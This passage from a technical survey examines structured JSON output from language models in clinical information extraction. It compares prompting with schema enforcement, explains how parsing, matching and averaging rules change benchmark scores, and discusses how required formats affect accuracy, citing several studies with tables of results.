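The extra value helps only if the model chooses it. *PhantomFill* (2026) tested how models fill in fields when they have no evidence for an answer. When every field allowed "insufficient_evidence", GPT-5.5 used it every time and Claude Opus nearly always did. Claude Sonnet still made up an answer 90% of the time, and nine open models did so 60% to 100% of the time. Constrained decoding cannot correct this, because an invented "yes" fits the template as well as a correct "not documented". A team testing a model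 should therefore include some notes that don't contain the answer.

OpenAI's guide similarly warns that a model will always try to follow the schema, and may invent values if the input is unrelated to the schema. The guide suggests telling the model what to return in such cases, but this may not be enough if the schema has no suitable value. In PhantomFill, an instruction had no effect on four of six models when the schema required an answer and offered no way to decline.

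### Why clinical researchers adopted grammars

An early clinical example shows why researchers turned to constrained decoding. In *Privacy-preserving large language models for structured medical information retrieval*, Wiest, Ferber and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 to look for five features in 500 patient histories: liver cirrhosis, ascites (fluid in the abdomen), abdominal pain, shortness of breath and confusion. They wanted a model that could run inside a hospital so that patient data would not have to leave.

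At first they just asked Llama 2 for JSON. The output was inconsistent, with missing brackets and unescaped characters that caused parsing errors. They then switched to llama.cpp, a program for running models on modest hardware, because it could enforce a grammar.

Their grammar also made the model give an excerpt from the history for each feature before writing "true" or "false", so that a reader could see what the answer was based on. OpenAI's output follows the order of the schema, but Anthropic's puts required fields before optional ones, so if the excerpt were optional and the answer required, the model would answer before giving the excerpt.

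The grammar kept the output in the required format, but many of the answers were still wrong. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, found 95% of the patients with ascites and correctly ruled it out in 95% of those without it. Because only 20 of the 500 patients had ascites, the model found 19 of them but also flagged about 24 patients who did not have it, giving a precision of 0.44. For confusion, it found 76% of cases with a precision of 0.54.

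The excerpts were not always reliable either. The smallest Llama 2 wrote "She had confusion present at admission" about a patient whose history did not mention confusion. The grammar required some text in the excerpt field but could not ensure that the text came from the history.

Researchers still use the approach with newer systems. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes an agent that plans patients' care. Its developers constrained the output with a JSON schema because prompting alone does not guarantee structure.

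### Admission notes with and without enforcement

*Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) is the most direct clinical comparison of prompting and enforcement. It used 70 English-language admission notes from a hospital in southern Taiwan, half from internal medicine and half from surgery. The model had to improve the wording of each note without changing any facts. This is editing rather than extraction, but the model still had to return four JSON fields: the revised note, a summary of changes, a list of missing or unclear information, and a list of safety concerns.

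The team tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a desktop computer: Mistral 7B, Meta's Llama 3 8B, and Med42, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra medical training. Each model processed every note three times under each of two conditions. In one, the prompt described the JSON and asked the model to output only that. In the other, the software also enforced the schema. If an answer was unreadable or broke the schema, the program tried once more. Not counting these retries, there were 1,260 calls (3 models × 70 notes × 3 runs × 2 conditions).

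With the prompt alone, the totals over three runs were:

| Model | Valid first time | Valid after retry | Failed | Notes valid first time in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 206 of 210 | 4 | 0 | 66 of 70 |
| Llama 3 8B (Med42) | 202 of 210 | 6 | 2 | 63 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 160 of 210 | 8 | 42 | 50 of 70 |

With the schema enforced, all three models produced valid output on the first attempt for every note in every run (630 of 630). This is strong evidence that enforcement works, but the outputs came from only 70 notes, so occasional failures are still possible.

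The first column overstates how well Meta's Llama did. Before judging an answer, the program extracted the JSON and repaired some common errors. Meta's Llama had put text before the JSON in all 210 answers and code fences around 167 of them. A program that accepts only JSON would have rejected them all. Enforcing the schema removed the extra text and the fences.

Retrying fixed only 8 of Mistral's 50 initial failures. Ten notes failed in all three runs, even after the retry, so something about those notes probably caused the problem. Another seven failed in some runs but not others. Any single run had 13 to 15 failed notes, fewer than the 17 that failed at least once across the three runs.

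Part of Mistral's trouble may have come from how the team had to send the prompt. Chat models usually accept a *system message* with general instructions and a *user message* with the request. Mistral's setup did not support a system message, so its instructions went into the user message with the note. To test the effect, Yang and colleagues ran Meta's Llama ten times on each note in both arrangements. Putting everything in the user message raised the rate of invalid first attempts from 1.7% (12 of 700) to 7.9% (55 of 700). After a retry, 2 calls still failed with separate messages and 35 with the combined message. But Mistral's first attempts failed 24% of the time, so the arrangement explains all of its failures only if Mistral is much more sensitive to it than Llama.

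Enforcement did not make the models edit more carefully. The team counted how many of the numbers in each original note reappeared in the revised one. With the schema enforced, the median was 70% for Mistral, 43% for Med42 and 33% for Meta's Llama, even though the prompt had told the models not to delete any facts. Without enforcement, the median for Meta's Llama was 50%. The count somewhat exaggerates the losses, since changing "50 mg" to "50mg" would count as a missing number, and no clinician checked whether the missing numbers mattered. Still, a revised admission note that has lost more than half of its numbers needs a careful look, even though it passed every format check. Testing whether enforcement itself tends to make answers worse would need experiments designed to measure accuracy.

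### Which method prevents which failure

A good prompt makes all the failures below less common but doesn't eliminate any of them. The last three columns show how the other methods affect each failure.

| Failure | What it looks like | Parsing and retrying | JSON mode | Schema enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code fence | three backticks before and after the JSON | removes it | prevents it | prevents it |
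| Added sentence | "Here is the extracted data:" | removes it | prevents it | prevents it |
| Unescaped or unquoted text | `"bp": 128/68` | detects it, can sometimes repair it | prevents it | prevents it |
| Wrong or missing field name | "drug_name" instead of "name" | detects it if the program checks the schema | no help | prevents it |
| Value outside the list | "by mouth" instead of "oral" | detects it if the program checks the schema | no help | prevents it |
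| Truncation | no closing brace | detects it, can retry with more space | no help | no help |
| Endless repetition | the same item until space runs out | detects it if the answer is cut off | no help | helps only if the schema limits the list's length |
| False or missing fact | nothing visible | no help | no help | no help |

"Prevents" here means when the software works as intended, and there are exceptions. Anthropic warns that a listed value may come back with different capitalization, so a program should ignore case when comparing values. A model may also refuse a request for safety reasons, and its reply may then be an ordinary sentence instead of JSON. OpenAI and Anthropic flag refusals and truncated answers in the response, and a program should check for those flags before trying to read the JSON.

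Constrained decoding also did not always produce valid output in *LEAF* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, October 2026), which had three models mark 35 symptoms as present, absent or not mentioned in 3,253 Chinese medical records. The share of valid output ranged from 96.0% to 100%, and in a small preliminary test one model, Phi-4, put code fences around some of its answers. A JSON grammar applied from the first token would have blocked those fences, so the constraint presumably did not cover the whole output. The study does not explain the failures, but they are a good reason to keep checking the output even when a schema is supposed to guarantee that it is valid.

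The error in the last row of the table is the most serious because no format check can find it. For the invented note, a problem list containing only "hypertension: present" would satisfy the schema but omit the chest pain and the mother's diabetes. A list that attributed the diabetes to the patient would also satisfy the schema, as would an empty list unless the schema required at least one item.

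## Turning answers into scores

To find the errors that a format check misses, a scoring program compares the model's answer with the reference labels. It does this in four steps:

1. *Parse*: find the answer in the output and split it into fields.
2. *Normalize*: convert different ways of writing the same thing, such as "50mg" and "50 mg", to one form.
3. *Match*: decide which extracted items agree with a reference label.
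4. *Aggregate*: combine the results into a score.

Each step involves choices, and different choices can give identical output very different scores.

### Parsing

*Strict scoring* counts any answer outside the template as a failure, even if its content is correct. *Lenient parsing* tries to recover the intended answer, for example by removing a code fence. The choice between them can decide whether a model passes. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) tested several models on turning doctors' notes into JSON and accepted only JSON. DeepSeek and Phi models consistently put code fences around their answers, and other models added "helpful" text, so their output counted as invalid. Only Llama 3.2 produced JSON that was itself broken, with commas missing from two responses.

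Sometimes the parser is at fault. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) examined the scoring programs of benchmarks that combine text and images. ScienceQA's program looks for the exact words "The answer is X.", but models usually wrote "The answer is (X)." The program could not read 507 answers from a Llama model, and 460 of them had those parentheses.

A parser can also read the wrong part of an answer. Some models mention several options before settling on one, so the programmer has to choose between using the first and the last. For another benchmark, MMAD, eleven scoring programs use the last option and two use the first. The same output from one reasoning model scored 0.784 with the last option and 0.689 with the first, even though all of it was in the required format.

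Adding examples to the prompt can cause more parsing failures if it changes how models phrase their answers. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), the original parser failed on 19.5% of answers without examples and 76% with five. For Llama 3.3 70B, five examples reduced F1 itself by about 0.27, and parser failures lowered the measured score by another 0.53. Scores from the original parser would have ranked it the worst model in the study, although it was the best one without examples.

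### Normalizing

Normalization usually starts by standardizing capitalization and spacing. Clinical text also needs a list of equivalents, so that "BD" matches "twice daily" and "HTN" matches "hypertension". But too much normalization hides errors. A program that strips all punctuation turns "2.5 mg" into "25 mg", so it would accept a tenfold overdose as correct.

Giving credit for similar spelling can also hide clinical errors. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested extraction from 995 synthetic office emails. Its F1 score gives full credit to a text value whose edit distance from the reference is at most 0.1. Edit distance here is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, relative to length. This tolerance is sensible for typing errors in emails, but it would also give full credit to a wrong dose, because "metoprolol 80 mg"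 differs from "metoprolol 50 mg" by only one character in sixteen, or about 0.06. A clinical scoring program should compare numbers as numbers and check drug names against a vocabulary.

Fixed lists of values avoid much of this work, but they make guessing easier. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on current Australian clinical policy, both with and without the relevant rule in the prompt. At first, 168 of 3,042 answers were wrong in both conditions. That number fell to 77 after some free-text fields were replaced with fixed lists. The original answers may have been correct but worded differently, or the lists may have made the questions easier. On the converted fields, the score a model could get by chance rose from zero to between 1.3% and 25%.

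### Matching

Scoring entity extraction requires a rule for how much of a phrase must match the reference. Under *exact matching*, returning "chest pain" for "severe chest pain" counts as two errors, one wrong item and one missing item. *Overlap matching* accepts any answer that shares words with the reference. It would accept "chest pain", but also "breast cancer" for "metastatic breast cancer", even though leaving out "metastatic" is a serious omission.

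Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, measured how much the matching rule affects scores. They tested five models on 52 scientific papers and scored the answers at three levels. Strict matching required agreement with the reference, medium matching also accepted extra detail, and lenient matching accepted missing detail as well. On questions that linked a study's population to its location or sample size, average F1 was 20.7 with strict matching, 42.7 with medium and 71.3 with lenient. On questions that required a calculated result, such as the median sample size, it was 39.0 at all three levels. These figures may not carry over to patient notes, but if clinical fields behave similarly, the matching rule will have a large effect on scores for symptoms and findings and a much smaller effect on scores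 for doses.

Tan and colleagues used another language model to judge whether two phrases meant the same thing. Two people who judged the same pairs agreed with each other on 93% of them. Where they agreed, the model gave the same answer 85% of the time. A judge with that error rate is accurate enough to detect a drop from 71 to 21, but not to separate two models whose scores are a point apart.

The program also needs a rule for repeats, because otherwise a model could raise its score by repeating itself. Tan and colleagues allowed each extracted item to match only one reference item and vice versa, so a model that lists metoprolol three times gets one correct item and two wrong ones, which lowers its precision.

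Finally, the program can score fields separately or require a whole record to be right. *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* (2026) gives both scores for heart MRI reports. The model got 99.65% of individual values right, but it got every value right in only 89.55% of reports. If errors were independent, accuracy would drop that much with only about 31 values per report. The score for individual values is more useful for a patient registry that corrects single fields, while the score for whole reports is more useful when one wrong value makes the record unsafe to use.

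### Aggregating

A *micro average* pools the items from all the notes before calculating the score. A *macro average* calculates a score for each note, or for each label, and averages those scores. Suppose a model finds 45 of 50 items in a long note and neither of the two items in a short one. Its micro-averaged recall is 45/52, or 0.87, while its macro-averaged recall over the notes is (0.90 + 0)/2 = 0.45. Micro averages mostly reflect long notes and common labels, while a few short notes or rare labels can change a macro average a lot.

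Wu and colleagues use micro-averaged F1 within each BRIDGE extraction task, then weight every task equally in the overall score. Tan and colleagues average over papers so that a paper with hundreds of findings doesn't dominate.

Even "accuracy" can have several meanings. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset extracted from hospital discharge summaries, defines item-level accuracy as the number of right items divided by the total of right, wrong and missed items. The model in the earlier scoring example had two right, one wrong and two missed, so its accuracy would be 2/5, or 0.40, although its F1 was 0.57. The dataset also leaves out items that reviewers judged ambiguous. That is reasonable when the note itself is unclear, but it removes some of the hardest cases from the score.

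F1 gives wrong and missed items the same weight. But *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026), which covers reports on X-ray studies of the heart's arteries, treats an invented measurement as worse than a missed one. It therefore reports separately how often the output was readable, how often the model correctly detected whether a measurement was present, and how often the value was exactly right.

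### What an unreadable answer is worth

When BRIDGE's scoring programs cannot read an answer in classification or another task with a fixed set of labels, Wu and colleagues replace it with a permitted label chosen at random. In extraction tasks, they treat an unreadable answer as empty.

Random replacement gives an unreadable answer the same expected credit as a guess. A model that never followed the template would still score about 50% on a yes-or-no task and about 20% on a task with five labels. Replacement also adds noise. If 40 of 200 answers on a five-label task are unreadable, the random choices alone typically shift the score by about 1.3 percentage points. Giving each unreadable answer a fixed credit of one fifth would produce the same average score without the noise.

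Scoring an unreadable answer as empty penalizes the model heavily when the note contains many items, but not at all when it contains none, because an empty answer is then correct. On the Turin form, where answering "unknown" to every item scored 0.963, a program that replaced unreadable answers with "unknown" would hide most failures. A benchmark therefore needs a separate code for failed calls, as a live database does.

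How much these rules matter depends on the valid-output rate. In BRIDGE, 88 of the 95 models had a rate above 80% without examples. Of the other seven, three were general models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and four were medical models. The table shows rates for BRIDGE's three best models without examples, and for some small and medical models.

| Model | No examples | Chain-of-thought | Five examples |
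|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.2% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking 2507 (small) | 98.5% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B (small) | 74.6% | 73.3% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (small) | 62.6% | 58.2% | 95.1% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Me-LLaMA 70B (medical) | 94.2% | 87.4% | 83.7% |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 90.6% | 24.4% | 92.7% |
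| Meditron 7B (medical) | 50.8% | 52.1% | 72.0% |

Some small or medically trained models, such as Qwen3 4B and MedGemma, did not have low rates. Wu and colleagues attribute the low rates of some medical models to weaker general instruction-following. BRIDGE's chain-of-thought prompts, which required a detailed analysis before the result, lowered the rate for 62 models. BioMistral's chain-of-thought score is based mostly on random labels and empty answers, so it shows very little about how well the model reads clinical text.

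### Separating format from accuracy

A simple formula separates the two parts of a classification score:

score = v × a + (1 − v) × c

Here v is the valid-output rate, a is the accuracy on valid answers, and c is the average credit for an invalid answer.

Take a task with five labels. Model A always follows the template and is right 85% of the time. Model B follows it 80% of the time and is right in 95% of those cases. Model A scores 85 under any rule, because it has no invalid answers. Model B's score depends on c:

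| Rule for invalid answers | Calculation for model B | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 0 | 76 |
| Random permitted label | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20 | 80 |
| Lenient parsing recovers them all, and 95% are right | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 95 | 95 |

The same outputs put model A ahead of model B by nine points under strict scoring and by five under BRIDGE's rule, but put model B ahead by ten with lenient parsing.

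The last row assumes that the recovered answers are as accurate as the others, but they may be less accurate. Neveditsin and colleagues found more format failures on longer notes, which may also be harder to read correctly. Model B overtakes model A only if more than 45% of its recovered answers are right, since 76 + 0.2 × 45 = 85. Model B's 95% covers only the questions it answered in a valid form. Model A could have scored 95% on those same questions and 45% on the rest, which would give its overall 85%. A fair comparison of reading ability therefore has to use questions on which both models gave readable answers.

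Some studies leave out unreadable answers, which would also give model B a score of 95. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) does this, but its parser failed on only 1.3% of a sample of 500 responses, so this has little effect on its results. The angiography researchers also removed unreadable answers before scoring the measurements, but reported the failures separately.

Published results do not always make clear whether a score counts failed outputs. With one kind of prompt in LLMStructBench, Phi-3 3.8B had an F1 of 0.95, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.96. But Tenckhoff and colleagues also report a document score, the share of completely correct answers multiplied by the share that did not fail outright. On that measure, GPT-4o scored 0.52 and Phi-3 3.8B scored 0.01. The Phi-3 models often failed to produce readable JSON with this prompt, so the F1 of 0.95 makes sense only if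 it excludes those failures.

The same formula helps in interpreting BRIDGE scores. Without examples, Llama 3.3 70B scored 39.9 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 39.1, but their valid-output rates were 98.8% and 94.5%. If invalid answers had earned nothing, the scores on valid answers would be 39.9 / 0.988 = 40.4 and 39.1 / 0.945 = 41.4, which reverses the order. These figures are upper limits because random labels earned some credit, and they ignore differences between tasks. The original gap was not statistically significant, and Llama 3.1's format errors could account for all of it.

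A similar calculation gives a better idea of how much of OpenBioLLM 8B's gain from examples came from format. Without examples, its score on valid answers was at most 14.2 / 0.561 = 25.3. If the examples had only raised the valid-output rate to 95.7%, the new score would have been at most 0.957 × 25.3 = 24.2, a gain of 10 points. The actual score was 33.1, so roughly nine points or more must have come from better answers, if the averages are a fair guide to the individual tasks.

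The valid-output rate must use the same units as the score, so if the score counts fields, the rate must count fields rather than attempts. In *ExtractBench* (2026), which covers non-clinical documents such as résumés and company filings, models produced valid JSON in 51% of attempts and got 72.9% of the fields in those answers right. Multiplying the two gives 37%, but the overall score was 4.6%. Valid answers covered only about 6.3% of all the fields, mainly because every attempt at the company filings failed, and those filings contained 84% of the fields. Multiplying 6.3% by 72.9% gives 4.6%. A hospital could see the same effect if models failed on its longest notes.

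### The same calculation for extraction

Suppose a model reads 100 notes that each contain ten entities, for a total of 1,000. Its answers for 20 notes are unreadable. On the other 80 notes, which contain 800 entities, its precision and recall are both 0.9, so it returns 800 items, of which 720 are correct and 80 are wrong.

If the unreadable answers count as empty, they add no wrong items, and precision remains 720/800 = 0.90. But the program now looks for all 1,000 entities, so recall falls to 720/1,000 = 0.72. F1 is then:

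2 × 0.90 × 0.72 / (0.90 + 0.72) = 0.80

F1 has fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, entirely because recall fell. Schema enforcement might recover most of the loss, whereas a better prompt about what to include would not help much. Someone who saw only the final precision and recall, though, would probably conclude that the model had overlooked information in the text.

The type of average also matters. If 80% of notes are readable and each has an F1 of 0.90, while the rest score zero, the macro average over notes is 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72. The same output can therefore have an F1 of 0.90, 0.80 or 0.72, depending on whether the score leaves out the unreadable notes, pools them with the others or averages note by note.

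### Format errors before repair

Most studies that repair their models' output publish only the repaired scores. In their study of scientific papers, Tan and colleagues also published the error rate before repair. The models had to return a JSON list under a specified field name, such as "answers". In one setup, the models received all the papers from a discipline at once, and in the other they processed one paper at a time before combining the results.

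| Model | Errors, all papers at once | Errors, one paper at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 10.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 16.9% | 65.4% |

These figures combine two problems. When Qwen 3.5 9B processed one paper at a time, 240 of its 255 errors were wrong field names, such as "result" or "data" instead of "answers". A program can fix those by renaming the field. When the model received all the papers at once, all 66 of its errors were empty lists. A program can read an empty list, so these are better described as failures to extract anything than as format errors.

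After the repair, which used both ordinary software and a language model, Qwen 3.5 9B nearly matched GPT-5.4 on simple questions about a study's location, sample size and population. Its F1 was 66.6 when working one paper at a time, compared with 67.7 for GPT-5.4. On questions that required several linked details about a study's variables and methods, it scored 42.6 one paper at a time and 20.3 with all the papers at once, even though it broke the format more often when working one paper at a time. Tan and colleagues did not publish F1 before the repair, so we can't tell how many points the repair added. But a strict program would have rejected about two thirds of Qwen's answers in the one-paper setup, and Qwen would have looked far worse than GPT-5.4.

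### Choosing between strict and lenient scoring

The case for strict scoring is that many real systems accept only fully valid JSON, as Tenckhoff and colleagues point out. If a hospital's software rejects an answer, the extracted information doesn't reach the patient's record, even if it is correct. Lenient scoring would overstate how useful the model is in such a setting.

Strict scoring can also reject a good model over a trivial formatting error. Software can easily remove a code fence, and schema enforcement eliminated invalid output in the Taiwanese study of admission notes. A hospital that plans to enforce a schema learns little from the formatting errors a model makes without one. It needs to know which model reads notes most accurately, and lenient scoring gives a better estimate of that, though an imperfect one because enforcing a format may change the answers.

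Lenient parsing also has risks. In the math study, 47% of the unreadable responses contained several contradictory answers. A parser that picks one of them may cause the response to be scored as correct. Programmers also tend to write repair rules after looking at some models' mistakes, which favors those models over ones that make different mistakes. The safest repairs remove or rename parts of the output without choosing between clinical values. Researchers should settle the rules before scoring and apply them to every model.

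*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sensibly treats the strict score as the official result and uses lenient parsing only to find out why an answer failed. Answers recovered by lenient parsing don't count in the ranking.

Strict scoring is better for choosing a system to install, provided that the test uses the same parser, retries and schema enforcement as the live system. An answer should then count as valid if the live system can repair it and as a failure if the system would reject it. Lenient scoring is more informative for comparing how well models read. The choice matters most for models that often break the format. When 99% of outputs are valid, the rule for invalid answers can change an accuracy score by at most one percentage point. That may be why *Same Outputs, Different Scores* found no robust change in the ranking of models when only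 this rule changed.

Since readers will have different uses in mind, a study should report these figures together:

- the valid-output rate for each task, counted in notes and, for extraction, also in fields;
- accuracy, or precision, recall and F1, on the valid answers alone, with the number of notes they cover;
- the same measures on all notes, with invalid answers counted as failures;
- the score after lenient parsing, with the exact repair rules;
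- the share of whole records with no errors.

The study should also state its matching rule and how it averages scores. For the extraction example above, the first three items would be a valid-output rate of 80%, precision and recall of 0.90 on the 80 notes with valid output, and precision of 0.90 with recall of 0.72 on all 100 notes. These figures would show that the lower recall on all 100 notes came from the unreadable answers. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* also recommends saving a sample of raw outputs and checking it by hand.

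## Measuring how a required format changes accuracy

A template can affect accuracy even when every answer is readable. A model might correctly write "the patient's mother has type 2 diabetes" in free text but attribute the diabetes to the patient when it has to fill in fields. Ordinary scoring would count this as a misreading of the note and would not show that the template caused it.

To find out whether a template has this effect, researchers run the same model on the same notes, score all the answers in the same way and vary only the format rules. There are three conditions to compare:

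1. *Free-form*: the prompt describes the task, and the model answers in its own words.
2. *Format request*: the prompt also contains an output template.
3. *Format request with enforcement*: the prompt is the same as in condition 2, and constrained decoding enforces the template.

The *format cost* is the accuracy that the model loses:

format cost = free-form accuracy − accuracy under the format

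Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right in free-form text, 86% when the prompt requests a format and 85% when the decoder also enforces it. The total loss is five points, four from the prompt and one from the decoder, so better decoding software could recover only about one point. A negative loss would mean that the format improved accuracy. Scoring should be lenient in all three conditions, because strict scoring would add unreadable answers to the loss.

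### The 2024 claim that formats harm reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that format restrictions significantly reduced models' reasoning ability. They tested five models on reasoning tasks, such as school math problems, and on classification tasks. In one classification task, the model read a patient profile and chose the most likely diagnosis from 49 diseases. The table compares free-form answers with answers to a prompt that requested JSON with particular fields. Scores are averages over several prompt wordings.

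| Model | Math, text | Math, JSON | Unreadable JSON answers in math | Diagnosis, text | Diagnosis, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 0.03% | 41.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 0.13% | 44.1 | 55.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | 60.07% | 33.8 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 22.75% | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 | 84.2 | not given | 22.9 | 53.0 |

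GPT-3.5 lost 27 points in math even though almost all of its answers could be parsed, so the format seemed to make its answers worse. Claude's 63-point loss is much weaker evidence, because 60% of its JSON answers could not be parsed. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, Claude scored 87.0, about the same as in free-form text. Tam and colleagues concluded that parsing errors were not the main reason for the differences between formats, which fits the result for GPT-3.5 but probably not the one for Claude.

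One of the largest losses came from the order of the output fields. In a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 scored 56.7 in free-form text and 1.8 in JSON mode. In JSON mode it always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before working through the problem. A schema that requires "reason" first can prevent this. GPT-4o mini, a later model, scored 86.1 on the same task with an enforced schema and 83.1 in free-form text. In math it scored 91.7 with a schema and 94.6 without.

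JSON improved the diagnosis scores of all five models, and Gemini reached 84.9 in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helped by limiting the possible answers. But JSON mode, unlike schema enforcement, would not normally limit a model to the 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues also suggest that free-form answers may have caused more parsing errors. If so, some of the gain came from answers that were easier to score.

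In a reply to the study, Will Kurt repeated its experiments on the same datasets and found that structured output improved the results, as Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*. Kurt argued that the original prompts for free-form and structured answers were not comparable. If one prompt explains the task better than the other, the difference in scores reflects the explanation as well as the format.

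### Separating the prompt from the decoder

In *The Format Tax* (April 2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick ran all three conditions on six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models, which are available only through their providers. The tasks were 500 competition math problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing assignments. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown (a simple markup for headings and lists) and LaTeX (a typesetting language for scientific documents).

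On the three reasoning tasks, a correct answer counted even if the model broke the format. For math, Lee and colleagues first used a program to find and compare the answers, but it missed many correct ones in the structured output. When they used a language model to judge the answers instead, the average accuracy loss in math fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss had come from the scoring.

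The table shows the average format cost on the reasoning tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Cost of the request alone | Cost with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano (closed) | 61.9 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
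| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | 70.8 | −2.5 | 15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9 | −2.5 | −4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open models were less accurate on average when asked to use a set format. Their mean accuracy was 61.5% in free-form text, 57.3% when the prompt requested the format and 55.7% when the decoder enforced it. Of the 5.8-point loss, 4.2 points came from the prompt and 1.6 from the decoder. Enforcement raised the share of valid answers from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not make the answers more accurate.

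Tests on individual combinations of model, task and format also suggested that the prompt was responsible for the change in accuracy. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations, and in 36 of those the effect was already present when the prompt only asked for the format. Most of the accuracy loss remained when the prompt described the format in more detail or included examples.

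One likely reason is that the format changes how much the model writes before it answers. The structured response was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of cases, and the median difference over all cases was 162 tokens. Answers changed from right to wrong most often when the format made the response much shorter or much longer. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that accuracy should fall less on tasks that need little reasoning, such as copying "50 mg" from a note, than on logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues also note that simpler extraction tasks may show smaller effects, though they did not test any.

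The three newer closed models did not lose accuracy on average from the format request alone. GPT-5.4 nano gained 13.5 points on logic puzzles with JSON, apparently because the template's reasoning field led it to work through the clues more carefully. Requiring a format therefore does not always lower accuracy, but Lee and colleagues caution that four closed models from three providers are too few to say whether leading models in general have overcome the problem.

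Enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's math accuracy by 59.4 points, because the model often filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". These answers were still valid XML. Enforcing JSON raised the model's math accuracy by 2.2 points. The researchers suspect that its training for structured output had concentrated on JSON, which is a good reason to choose JSON when a provider enforces the format.

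Requesting LaTeX also lowered the judge's quality scores on the writing assignments, by 4.8 to 15.7 points across the five models reported. The scores stayed low after the researchers removed the LaTeX commands, so the markup alone does not explain the drop. This result matters more for drafting a discharge letter than for filling in a drug list.

### Answering first and formatting afterwards

*Two-pass extraction* avoids much of the loss of accuracy by using two calls. The model answers in free-form text in the first call, then converts that answer to the template in the second, with or without format enforcement.

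Lee and colleagues found that two passes significantly improved accuracy over one pass in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. When they let models write a hidden reasoning trace before a structured answer in a single call, the average gain was larger, at 9.2 points, but accuracy fell significantly in 11 of the 72 comparisons.

Two-pass answers sometimes scored higher than the original free-form answers, by about eight points for OLMo 3.1 32B on the science questions. The second call must have corrected some answers or made correct ones easier for the scoring program to find. In a clinical system, a second call that changes answers could help, but it could also replace a correct value with a wrong one.

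In the older experiments by Tam and colleagues, two-pass accuracy was almost the same as free-form accuracy for most models. Llama 3 8B did slightly worse because it made mistakes in the conversion.

For the invented note, the first call might return: "The patient takes 50 mg of metoprolol by mouth twice a day for hypertension and has no chest pain. The patient's mother has type 2 diabetes." The second call would turn this into one drug entry and three problem entries. But if the first answer included only "a family history of diabetes", the second call would have no information about which relative had it. The first prompt should therefore still list and define the details to extract, and leave out only the layout.

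Giving the second call the original note as well would let the model fill such gaps, but also reinterpret the note. If the second call receives only the first answer, a reviewer can compare the two outputs to find which call made a mistake. Either way, two calls take longer and use roughly twice as many tokens as one, which is hard to justify for a model whose accuracy doesn't measurably drop when the format is required.

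### Why other general studies found smaller or different effects

Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks with free-form text, JSON, XML and YAML. To keep the prompts comparable, they converted one template into each format and always asked for a reasoning part and an answer. They also varied the role that the prompt assigned to the model, to separate the instruction's effect from the format's. They found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

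The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two significance levels. At the usual 5% level, format had a significant effect in two of the 24. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so there is little evidence that format generally affects GPT-4o's accuracy. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 96.5% when the model used JSON to track objects that people had swapped, and rose when it used YAML to join letters.

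A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. On questions about running computer systems, accuracy was 25% with free-form text and 33% with JSON, but the test could not distinguish that gap from chance. A hospital would want to know about an eight-point difference, so it should consider the range of plausible effects as well as statistical significance.

Smaller models were more sensitive to the required format, which changed their accuracy in 7 of 24 results. The format consistently had no effect on OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. This fits what Lee and colleagues found, that a separate reasoning trace removes most of the loss of accuracy, but o3 may also have been a stronger model in other ways.

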